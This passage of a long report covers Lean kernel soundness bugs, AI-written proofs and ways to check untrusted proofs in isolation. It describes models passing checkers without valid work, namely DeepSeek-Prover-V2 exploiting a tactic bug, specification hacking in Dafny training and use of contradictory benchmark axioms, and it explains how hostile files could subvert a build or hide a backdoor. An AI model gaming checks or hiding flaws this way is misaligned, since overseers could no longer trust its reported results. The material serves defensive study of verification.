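Both of them expect more soundness bugs. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, is betting that Lean offers so many ways to inspect a proof that one of them will expose a trick. In Kumar's case, writing the bad definition out as ordinary source text was enough to produce an error. The Collatz episode is only weak evidence for Thomas's view, because people immediately suspect a disproof of a famous conjecture and Kumar had little reason to hide the trick well. Thomas also worries about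 a small exploit inside an enormous proof, which is the more likely case now that models can write millions of lines.

These questions matter because mathematicians increasingly receive AI-written proofs along with a statement that Lean has checked them. Around 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) rejects both the view that such papers must be correct and the view that soundness bugs make the check nearly worthless, and the events of July support neither view.

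### A smaller kernel or several kernels

Two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the real problem is that kernels like Lean's and Rocq's contain too much. Set theory and the simple type theory behind HOL Light start from a few basic principles, from which users construct everything else, including data types, recursive functions and arithmetic. A mistake in one of these constructions leads to a failed proof and can't produce a contradiction.

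Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil", and he admits that the honest way is unpleasant. To define a recursive function, for example, Isabelle has to find an ordering in which every call gets smaller and then prove that a function with the required behaviour exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but programmers have to do it only once, and afterwards it is automatic.

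Paulson also criticizes proof terms, which de Moura and others value because anyone can recheck them with a different program. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first car breaks down.

Rocq's own list includes a bug that Enrico Tassi found in 2014 by running Rocq's separate checker on a large library of mathematics. Rocq wasn't storing some universe constraints in its compiled files. According to the list, people could have exploited this bug by mistake. The separate checker caught an error that the main system had let through, but it isn't fully independent, since several bugs on the list affect both it and the kernel.

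Paulson's argument about size is stronger. Lean already does some of what Paulson recommends, because it translates recursive functions into simpler ones outside the kernel. Nested data types are an exception, and the Collatz bug was in how Lean handles them. According to *Lean4Lean*, they are also one of the Lean 4 additions that mean an earlier proof of Lean's consistency no longer applies directly. In Rocq, too, much of the trouble comes from features that the kernel includes for convenience or speed.

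A proof assistant could have a small kernel without giving up proof terms, although Paulson treats the two as closely connected. Breitner's project lean-inductive-models takes steps towards combining a small kernel with proof terms. The idea is to translate Lean's data types into simpler forms and have a kernel for a simpler theory check the translation. Users would then no longer need to trust Lean's complicated rules for data types, and anyone could still recheck the result.

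De Moura's best argument for proof terms is that they are data, so a kernel can check them in a separate process, where the program that produced them cannot interfere. In an LCF system, tactics and kernel normally run in the same process, and only the programming language protects the kernel from the tactics. HOL Light, for example, is written in OCaml, whose `Obj.magic` function can make any value pass as a theorem.

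In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) considered a contractor who cuts corners in a verified operating system and hides it, but thought that designing a proof assistant to guard against such people "smacks of paranoia". Paulson preferred proofs that people can read for themselves. That remains good advice for proofs of ordinary length, but nobody will read a proof of 13 million lines.

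Length is also a problem for de Moura's approach. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that the current method of exporting proofs for other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on rechecking only what has changed. So Paulson was right that storing proofs takes a lot of resources, but de Moura's argument is stronger when a proof may come from someone trying to cheat.

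### What a verified kernel would settle

Both sides of this argument agree that a kernel with a correctness proof would be better. Paulson calls Candle, a version of HOL Light with such a proof, the "ultimate" choice for soundness, and Kumar is one of Candle's authors. The longest-running attempt for Lean is lean4lean, which includes a kernel, a formal description of Lean's type theory, and an unfinished proof that the kernel follows that description.

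In August, the consistency proof in that work didn't yet cover data types defined by constructors, so it didn't cover the code with the nested-type bug. De Moura writes that attempting to finish the proof would have exposed the bug. That is very likely, because the proof would have required every part of a definition to obey the typing rules, and the kernel didn't check this.

A finished proof would rule out programming mistakes in lean4lean. It wouldn't directly prove anything about the official C++ kernel, but lean4lean follows that kernel closely enough that work on the proof should reveal any fault in the method they share. Mistakes that exist only in the C++ code, such as memory errors, could remain.

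In October, de Moura announced con-leche, the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets everything con-leche accepts in terms of sets. False corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one. The kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to follow within a few months.

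The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the Lean compiler and runtime that compile and run it, and the lean-zip test had revealed a buffer overflow in that runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler or runtime bug is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. Together they give better protection than two unproved kernels, in which an attacker could exploit ordinary programming mistakes.

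This arrangement is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but the bug would have had to affect this particular proof. People can also recheck the proof with nanoda, which shares no code with either kernel.

Even a perfect kernel depends on an assumption that nobody can prove from within the system. The consistency proof assumes the consistency of ZFC, the standard set theory used as a foundation for mathematics, extended with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Earlier work had shown that Lean's type theory and this extended set theory are either both consistent or both inconsistent.

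Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's theory exactly when it has one in this set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if a correct kernel accepts a disproof of it, mathematicians will have as much reason to believe the result as if somebody had proved it in this set theory.

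## Do AI systems already use these loopholes to get past a checker?

AI systems already do this, although most published cases exploit badly written tasks rather than kernel bugs. A person chose to exploit the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but in the clearest cases below, developers only rewarded a model for passing a checker, and it found ways to pass without doing the intended work.

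### How a reward can teach a loophole

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to write proofs. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write attempts like the accepted ones. If the reward depends only on whether the checker accepts an attempt, one that passes because of a fault in the checker gets the same reward as a valid proof.

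Hard problems make this worse. Some common training methods score each attempt by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. But if one passes because it happens to trigger a fault in the checker, that attempt gets all the credit, and training pushes the model towards whatever made it different.

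The model therefore has to find the fault by accident only once. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), the Lean user GasStationManager expected every model trained this way to use any exploit it finds, because "as far as it is concerned it is outputting correct proofs".

### Accident, shortcut or deception

An invalid proof that the checker accepts may be an accident, a learned shortcut or a deliberate deception, and the proof may look the same in each case.

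An accident is an ordinary mistake that the checker happens to miss. A model that had never trained against that checker would make the same mistake about as often.

A learned shortcut is a habit that training strengthens because it earns a reward. It should become more common during training, appear mostly on problems the model can't otherwise solve, and fade if the developers close the loophole and continue training. The best evidence of one would be a record of the model's attempts throughout training.

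A model is being deceptive only if it internally treats the proof as invalid and still presents it as valid. A habit of using a trick that works is not enough. Evidence of deception could include written reasoning that admits the proof is invalid, or steps that hide the trick from human readers but don't help it get past the checker. It would also be suspicious if the model behaved differently when it had reason to expect an inspection.

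### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing warning

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. It comes in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both can write out their reasoning first or go straight to the proof.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), reported that the large model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems up to olympiad level. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a competition for undergraduates. The paper then described an "unexpected finding": without written reasoning, the small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one couldn't, bringing the total to 62. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the scores on PutnamBench were:

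| Model | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 49 | 16 |
| Small | 11 | 23 |

Written reasoning tripled the large model's score but halved the small model's, which should have looked odd. DeepSeek's explanation was that the small model had discovered a skill. Unlike the large model, the small one often used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of finite and infinite sets.

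Lean users found a different explanation within a day. On May 1, Wang Jingting pointed out on the Lean community's forum that the two example proofs in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything of substance (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). Jason Rute agreed and noticed that one of them ignored most of the problem's assumptions. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, had also raised concerns about the proofs.

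Both examples used a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem that would complete the proof. If the search fails, the tactic lists suggestions and fills the gap with the same placeholder that `sorry` leaves. Lean should then warn that the proof is unfinished.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains why the warning never appeared. In Lean versions before 4.20, the search tactic could leave its placeholder without logging an error. The step through cardinal numbers then caused a mismatch in universe levels, and Lean stopped processing the theorem before issuing the warning or passing the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek's test software detected no error and counted the problem as solved.

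The kernel never received these proofs, so it was not at fault. DeepSeek had mistaken the step that triggered the bug for a skill with cardinal numbers.

Forum members soon found a third case among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. It was in the benchmark's validation half, which developers use during training, not the test half behind the 88.9% score. In a May 5 summary, Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench.

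Better checking would have caught them. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9, which was already about ten months old, and version 4.18 did show the warning for the miniF2F proof. Software from the team behind Kimina, a competing model, classed one of the PutnamBench proofs as unfinished. According to Rute, running Lean's command to list the theorem's axioms would also have worked, because Lean 4.9 would have reported that no such theorem existed.

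#### What DeepSeek corrected

DeepSeek's headline results mostly held up. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, used a stricter tool to recheck the 49 proofs that DeepSeek had submitted, and all of them passed. The official score still fell to 47 because two of the problems contained mistakes that made them much too easy.

In July 2025 DeepSeek revised its paper and acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It also withdrew the faulty miniF2F proof, which reduced its score in one category of the validation set from 18 out of 18 to 17.

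The revised paper maintains that the large model didn't use the trick. GasStationManager doubted this because the corrected figure appears in a table of the large model's results. But that table counts the problem among 220 that DeepSeek solved while still building its training data. According to the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter prover working with a general-purpose model achieved that result, 90.2% of the validation set, so the faulty proof may also have come from a small model.

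#### Which kind of false pass was it?

The small model most likely learned the trick as a shortcut. The trick requires a failed library search and an unrelated detour through cardinal numbers. In one published example, about a grid filled with 1s and −1s, the detour serves no mathematical purpose. The small model made such detours frequently, and it passed problems that the much larger model couldn't solve.

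Rute reasonably objected that a model that had really learned the trick could have used it to "solve" every problem. The small model passed only 23 of 658, so it had at most partly learned the trick. Another forum member suggested that training had stopped before the model came to rely on it. DeepSeek's training records would show whether the model was using the trick more often over time, but the company hasn't published its training code and rarely discusses its work in public.

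The small model showed no sign of deception. It wrote no reasoning in this mode, so we can't tell whether it treated the proofs as invalid. It did nothing to hide the search tactic, which a human reader spotted almost at once.

### Programs that satisfy an empty specification

A model can also pass a checker that works perfectly if the specification requires too little. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan (2026) trained an open model to write Dafny programs that meet a given specification. The model earned full reward for a program that verified and partial reward for one that only compiled. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%.

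Tan then looked at the five problems for which the training run had saved the model's answers. The answers had become short and repetitive. For a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. For a problem about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it.

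Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because they meet their specifications. Tan calls this behaviour "specification hacking". It is a learned shortcut, but five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from it.

Tan next used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, hard enough and not too revealing. In a new training run on these tasks, the best reward on held-out problems was 24.7%. The difference between this run and the earlier one doesn't measure the amount of cheating, since the new tasks were also harder and came from more varied sources. A later run, using a larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, raised the share of programs that verified from 9.7% to 31.1%.

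From the start, Tan's software rejected any answer that changed the specification, assumed something false or switched off verification. In the later run, Tan also deducted half a point for such answers. These checks were a precaution, and they didn't cover any of the thesis's examples of hacking.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes similar precautions with Verus, the verification tool for Rust. Models had to prove properties of systems originally described in TLA+, a language for modelling distributed software. They couldn't edit the system's description or add an assumption that would make the proof trivial. These safeguards, too, don't show how often models try to do either.

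When the project used a language model to translate the properties from TLA+ into Verus, 1,235 of the 13,608 the model judged provable (9%) came out trivial or vacuous, so Verus accepted them without any proof. A rule-based translator had this problem in 145 of 6,070 cases (2.4%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the rule-based translator could handle only about a third of the properties. Nothing suggests the language model gained anything by producing these empty statements, so they look like accidents.

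A model in this setup can also avoid a difficult proof by claiming that the property is false. Strelbytska and colleagues describe one run in which a second model, acting as reviewer, rejected such a claim, and the first model then proved the property.

### Axioms and weakened statements in Lean benchmarks

Lean benchmarks contain many openings of this kind, and most were there before any model attempted the problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks. These contained about 10,000 problems, counting a problem once for each version it appears in. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them the software proved that there was an error, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions.

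Half of those 398, or 199, were axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench, which DeepSeek had published along with its model. A model can cite an axiom that is already in the problem file instead of adding its own. In another forum thread, Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Rute warned that some of these axioms contradicted each other, so a model could use them to prove anything. Rute thought it possible that DeepSeek's model had "solved" some problems this way. The count of 199 includes every axiom available in the benchmark, whether or not a model used it.

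DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledges that the company's model did exploit a contradiction in another benchmark. The problem was meant to assume that a repeating sequence of letters had no shorter repeat. The Lean version failed to exclude a repeat of length zero, which every sequence has, so the assumption was always false and anything could be proved from it.

Weakened statements can raise scores without any dishonesty by the model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems, than on the original. They also mention a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose Lean version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of that version in 2025.

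Faulty problem statements can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to solve as written. Two models had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two.

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) found that 11 of 197 published proofs by Kimina (5.6%) used `native_decide`, a declared escape hatch that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the rules of the test. The paper also used an automatic comparison of meaning to estimate that 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set didn't match the original problems, but this figure describes the test set rather than the model's behaviour.

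### What models do under strict checking

There is also good evidence that models don't depend on these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues checked 438 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and every one passed the strictest version of their test. DeepSeek had originally reported 439 solutions, so the 438 are probably what remained after it withdrew the faulty one. GasStationManager's check of the original collection in May 2025 likewise found only that one invalid proof. The exploit that attracted so much attention accounted for about 0.2% of the published miniF2F solutions. (Some results can't be audited at all. The "released proofs" of another model, Goedel-Prover-V2, turned out to be the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.)

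Newer systems do far better under tighter rules. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, list three ways an AI agent might cheat: weakening the theorem, leaving part of the proof unfinished or adding an axiom. Their system, EasyProver, blocks all three by fixing the statement in advance and accepting only complete proofs that use approved axioms. They present this as a precaution. Under these rules, EasyProver proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems and proved or disproved all 189 statements in a program verification benchmark.

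Declared escape hatches are easy to detect and block, but the fault in DeepSeek's case was undeclared. A single text search found the bad miniF2F file once people knew which tactic to look for, but nobody would have known to search for that tactic beforehand.

These results show that models can produce valid proofs when shortcuts are blocked, but not how often the models try a shortcut first. Developers could count the attempts that their checks reject and publish the number. A strict check at the end of training removes false proofs from the results, but by then the model may already have learned to take shortcuts. GasStationManager therefore advised developers to use the safest available check during training, even if it is slower.

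## How can a proof or program from an untrusted author be checked?

The safest way to check a Lean proof is to keep the author's code separate from both the theorem statement and the program that reports whether the proof is valid. An ordinary build provides neither separation. It runs the author's code in the same process as the kernel, and the user relies on that process to report whether the build succeeded.

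### Why a successful build proves little

A Lean file can run programs while Lean is reading it, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, pointed out that just opening a file can run them. In the same discussion, Niels Voss described a file that alters the Lean installation so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. Such a file could also change the command that lists a theorem's axioms, so neither the build nor the list would show a problem. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich called running metaprograms in the same process "inherently problematic for absolute soundness".

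Rust has a similar weakness. A Rust package can include a build script and procedural macros, which are functions that generate code. Both run on the developer's machine during compilation, with the developer's permissions, so they can delete files or replace the compiler without using unsafe code.

An author can also produce a misleading build without attacking anything. Rute gives a two-line file that makes Lean read the plus sign as multiplication and then proves a theorem that Lean displays as 1 + 0 = 0. The theorem actually means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. The build succeeds and the list of axioms is clean. The file also passes lean4checker, a tool that replays compiled proofs through the kernel, because the proof is valid.

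The Lean Language Reference lists four checks in order of increasing strictness: the editor's tick marks, the list of axioms, lean4checker, and comparator. Replaying a proof with lean4checker catches a metaprogram that added a theorem without having the kernel check it, but doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. Several people said that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, but Rute replied that this wouldn't have been enough, because it doesn't check that the theorem exists at all. The reference now recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI output as such.

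### A strict check, step by step

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) presents a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which language models tried to prove or disprove in Lean. The models had access to a command line, so they could in principle have tampered with Lean, its libraries or the file containing the conjecture. Adamczewski therefore split each attempt across three containers (isolated environments) without network access. The model works in one, a second compiles its proof, and a third gives the verdict.

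Before the model starts, whoever wants the proof writes the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and keeps a copy that the model can't edit. In OEIS Open, the scoring container compiles its own copy. With comparator, the user must also not compile the submission on the same machine beforehand, because the submission could rewrite the statement file during compilation. The user still has to trust that the statement, including every definition it uses, means what it should.

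The next step is to compile the proof in isolation. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's container, and it is compiled in another container with a clean copy of Lean, so any changes the model made to its own copy have no effect. Hostile code can still take over the second container while the proof compiles, but the verdict comes from outside it. The user now has to trust the isolation, which can be flawed. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, users have to run comparator through an extra command because of a known hole in its sandbox.

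Compilation produces a binary file containing the proof terms, and hostile code may have written anything into it. Lean copies the file directly into memory and follows the addresses inside it, so a malformed file could compromise the program that reads it. Comparator avoids this by exporting the proof, inside the sandbox, to a simpler format that it can validate. A subverted exporter can only produce a different proof, which must still pass the remaining steps. The program that reads the exported proof must also be correct.

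OEIS Open skips the export step, and its scoring container reads the binary file directly. An author who could forge a file that takes control of the program reading it could therefore tamper with the verdict. This is much harder than cheating in an ordinary build, but comparator's developers thought it worth preventing.

A kernel that has never run any of the author's code then replays the proof, checking every definition and theorem again. This catches theorems that bypassed the kernel and faulty terms that a tactic produced. It also protects against the kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July, which could be exploited only from inside the kernel's own process. The replay still depends on the kernel being correct, and it did not catch the bug behind the false Collatz disproof.

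The checking program now compares the theorem in the replayed proof with the user's copy of the statement. The name, the type and the definitions that the statement depends on must all match. Rute's theorem would fail because, in the form the kernel checks, it is about multiplication. DeepSeek's missing theorems would fail because there would be nothing to compare. The comparison code has to be correct too.

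Finally, the checking program lists the axioms behind the theorem and rejects any that aren't on an approved list, which normally has three entries:

- `propext` is propositional extensionality, discussed earlier in connection with Rocq.
- `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, for example the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks a value from any type that has one, even when nobody can say which value.

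Both `sorry` and `native_decide` make a proof depend on other axioms, so proofs that use them fail the check. A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes axioms that nobody anticipated. The remaining assumption is that Lean's logic is consistent with these three axioms.

In May 2025, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected in Rute's thread that replaying a proof together with all its libraries takes too long for an AI training loop. That objection has since weakened. In November 2026, the fastest kernel on a public test site checked Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for Lean's official kernel.

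### SafeVerify and comparator

OEIS Open used SafeVerify, which GasStationManager adapted from lean4checker. The PutnamBench leaderboard has also used SafeVerify for some submissions. The organisation that develops Lean later released comparator, originally for the AIMO series of AI mathematics competitions. According to their documentation, the two tools do the same job but take different precautions.

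| | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The user compiles both files first | The tool compiles both files in a sandbox |
| What it reads | Lean's binary files | Exported proofs |
| Imported libraries | Not replayed unless the user changes the script | Replayed with the proof |
| Permitted axioms | Three, listed in the script | Listed in a settings file |
| Kernels | Lean's official kernel | The official kernel, with nanoda as an option |

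Comparator is the better choice against a hostile author because it provides its own isolation and doesn't read the binary files. SafeVerify can check the statement just as strictly, but the user has to build the environment it runs in, as Adamczewski did.

Adamczewski also ran comparator on every submission by Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model on the full benchmark. SafeVerify had accepted 147 of them. Comparator rejected five of those, all for conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, so the score fell to 144. This close agreement is good evidence that the models weren't getting invalid proofs past SafeVerify's own code. It is weaker evidence that the kernel is sound, because both tools rely on it, or that the conjectures were translated correctly into Lean, because Adamczewski took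 them from an earlier project without reviewing the translations.

Neither tool can fully check a task that leaves part of the statement for the solver to fill in. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a task that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver has to supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so somebody also has to look at the answer.

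### What a second kernel adds

Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept 1 in 100 flawed proofs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth as many as either kernel would alone.

The calculation fails if the kernels share code. Suppose half of each kernel's 100 misses come from a routine that both contain. Both then accept the same 50 flawed proofs, so at least 1 in 200 flawed proofs gets through. Each kernel still misses 1 in 100, so nobody can tell from those rates alone how much protection the pair gives.

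It also fails if the author looks for bugs, even when the kernels have nothing in common. The rate of 1 in 100 applies only to flaws that arise by chance. An attacker needs one bug in each kernel and a proof that triggers both, as Kumar's Collatz proof did in July. If an attacker has an even chance of finding a usable bug in each kernel, and can combine any two, a false proof will pass both kernels 1 time in 4.

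Tests of existing kernels show how related their mistakes can be. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean kernels on the same set of proofs, had five checkers in February 2026, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. By late November it had 36, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Of these, 27, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs in the set, while the other nine accepted at least one.

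Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof. Each of the six accepted between two and six invalid proofs in total, so unrelated mistakes would almost never have led them all to accept the same one. Judging by their names, some of the six are versions of the same program, but not all. Programmers who work separately can still find the same rule confusing.

A perfect score in the arena is reassuring only about known problems, because somebody has to think of a test before the site can include it. The code can also show that one kernel was derived from another, which the scores don't. The lean4lean kernel also rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation".

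Lean now makes it easy to check a proof with several kernels. Since version 4.35.0, released by October 2026, it has included the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. De Moura recommends that people run this on their own projects and report any disagreement between the kernels.

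These kernels aren't all independent of one another, but the proved checking method behind con-leche and con-ron provides assurance that extra testing can't. As de Moura describes it, `lake check` rechecks the theorems a project contains. Someone who receives a project from a stranger still has to check that these are the right theorems.

### Whether it is the right theorem

In November 2026 Xena set out four questions for anyone who says that Lean has checked a result, particularly if AI wrote the code:

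1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The tools described above can check most of this, but a person has to check the first point, whether the formal statement means what was intended. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse, because every kernel will accept the proof.

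OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, but Xena counted about 38 (13%) whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI published the code to accompany the papers and didn't claim that it stated their main theorems. Xena's impression is that some of the translations into Lean were unfinished. Xena has no reason to think that the remaining results would fail the four tests, but many of them have not yet been tested.

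Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Understanding the Lean statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, many from an AI-written library. Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Compiling the proof can also be difficult. Xena ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, and could compile them only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

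A small website written by AI models applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the site overstated what the files proved. Running more kernels wouldn't have revealed any of those errors. Two of the files also no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and eight unedited theorems now relied on an axiom that, according to the site, they didn't use. A change in Lean's library had caused this, so a list of axioms should include the version of Lean that produced it.

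A Lean proof of a paper's theorem doesn't necessarily support the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. A model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a step. The theorem is still true if the Lean statement is faithful, but a reader who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

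The last assumption is that Lean's logic is consistent. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and then led a project to verify the proof by computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) finds "some reassurance" about Lean's logic in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner's translations between set theory and type theory are part of the work that relates Lean's consistency to that of set theory with inaccessible cardinals, so mathematicians who trust Lean's logic are assuming little more than they already do.

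This part of Hales's assessment seems right, but it concerns the logic, not the software that implements it. De Moura says the Collatz bug was an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Someone deciding whether to believe an AI-written proof should therefore worry much less about the logic than about the theorem statement and the kernel.

### What carries over to ordinary programs

Isolation also works for programs without proofs. A user can compile generated code in a container with no network access, discard the container afterwards, and never compile the code on a machine that holds passwords or the project's tests. Writing the requirements beforehand works in part, because the user can write tests that the model can't see or edit, but these cover only the inputs somebody thought of, whereas a theorem can cover all of them.

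Permitting only listed packages and banning unsafe code is like permitting only listed axioms in a proof, but it is a weaker control because a permitted package can still open files or network connections. Comparing builds from several compilers is like checking a proof with several kernels, and is likewise weaker if the compilers share code.

A Lean proof comes with a complete record of its reasoning, which a small program can replay to check the proof without trusting its author. An ordinary program can't be checked this way because it comes with no record of why it is correct, and usually no complete statement of what it should do.

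When a program is written and proved correct in Lean, the kernel can check a theorem about the program's definition, but not the faster code that a library may substitute for it. Voss estimated that Lean has hundreds of these substitutions, which, unlike axioms, are not tracked. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the SafeVerify tool can't easily detect them in compiled files, and users may want to search the source for them and ban them.

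SafeVerify rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. Voss illustrates why with a homework exercise in which students have to write a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A student could prove that such a program exists without writing one, then use `partial` to define a function that has the required type but loops forever instead of returning a prime.

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody has to run it again, so any hostile code that came with it can stay in the discarded container. But a program is useful only if somebody runs it, usually outside the container and with access to real data. However good the checking is, the user therefore also has to limit which files and network connections the program can reach while it runs.

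## Could generated code use an escape hatch to hide a backdoor?

Limiting what a program can reach matters most when its author may have planted a flaw in it. In a restricted language, an escape hatch could help to hide such a backdoor. The argument has three steps:

1. A reviewer relies on the language's guarantee and reads the code less closely.
2. An escape hatch removes the guarantee.
3. The resulting flaw looks like an honest mistake, or doesn't appear in the source at all.

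The sudo demonstration showed that a backdoor can get past both source review and a proof about the source, but human researchers wrote that backdoor, and they worked in C. The evidence on models and restricted languages is more scattered and is weakest for the first step.

### Do reviewers trust a guarantee too much?

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) has the best figures on human reviewers, drawn from Google's Android team. It reports that changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than changes in C++. Much of that difference may come from fewer revisions rather than less careful reading. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions, so if both averages describe the same changes, each round of review is only about 6% shorter. Developers also undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, which suggests that faster review isn't letting more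 ordinary mistakes through. None of these figures measures how well reviewers catch deliberate flaws.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models as code reviewers on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The models also received notes that looked like the output of a program-analysis tool. Some of these notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

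Across the 16,572 audits, false alarms did little harm, because the models often looked for the check and found it. False assurances did more harm. They lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. Telling the models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step worked better, and raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained less, and its gain could have been chance.

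A language's guarantee is also an assurance that some kind of flaw is absent, so this result gives the first step some indirect support. But the notes were about particular operations in C and C++, and a model might treat a general fact about Rust differently.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) used a design that would suit the question better. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners spent 15 minutes comparing clean and backdoored scripts without knowing that any contained a backdoor. The researchers then told them what to look for and gave them five more minutes. The researchers warn that 14 people are too few for broad statistical conclusions. The scripts also define AI models, so the study doesn't test a language's guarantee. A larger study could use the same two stages to compare reviewers who believe the compiler has ruled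 out memory errors with reviewers who don't.

### A lost guarantee is not yet a backdoor

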